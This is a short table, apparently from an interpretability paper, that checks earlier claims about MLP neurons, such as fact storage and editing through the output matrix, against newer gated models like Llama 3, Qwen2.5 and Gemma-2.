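| A few neurons store each fact | BERT | Largely untested, and doubtful | Known circuits are larger, and the claim is in dispute for ungated models too |
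| Changing the output matrix edits facts | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Holds in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | The output matrix is still linear; the failure in Gemma-2 probably has another cause |
| Neurons that weaken what they read sit early | GPT-2, OPT | Fails when judged by weights | They sit late in 12 gated models, but gating may not be the cause |
| Neurons that are active more often tend to write against what they read | GPT-2, Pythia-160M | Holds in the one model tested | OLMo-7B shows the same relation |
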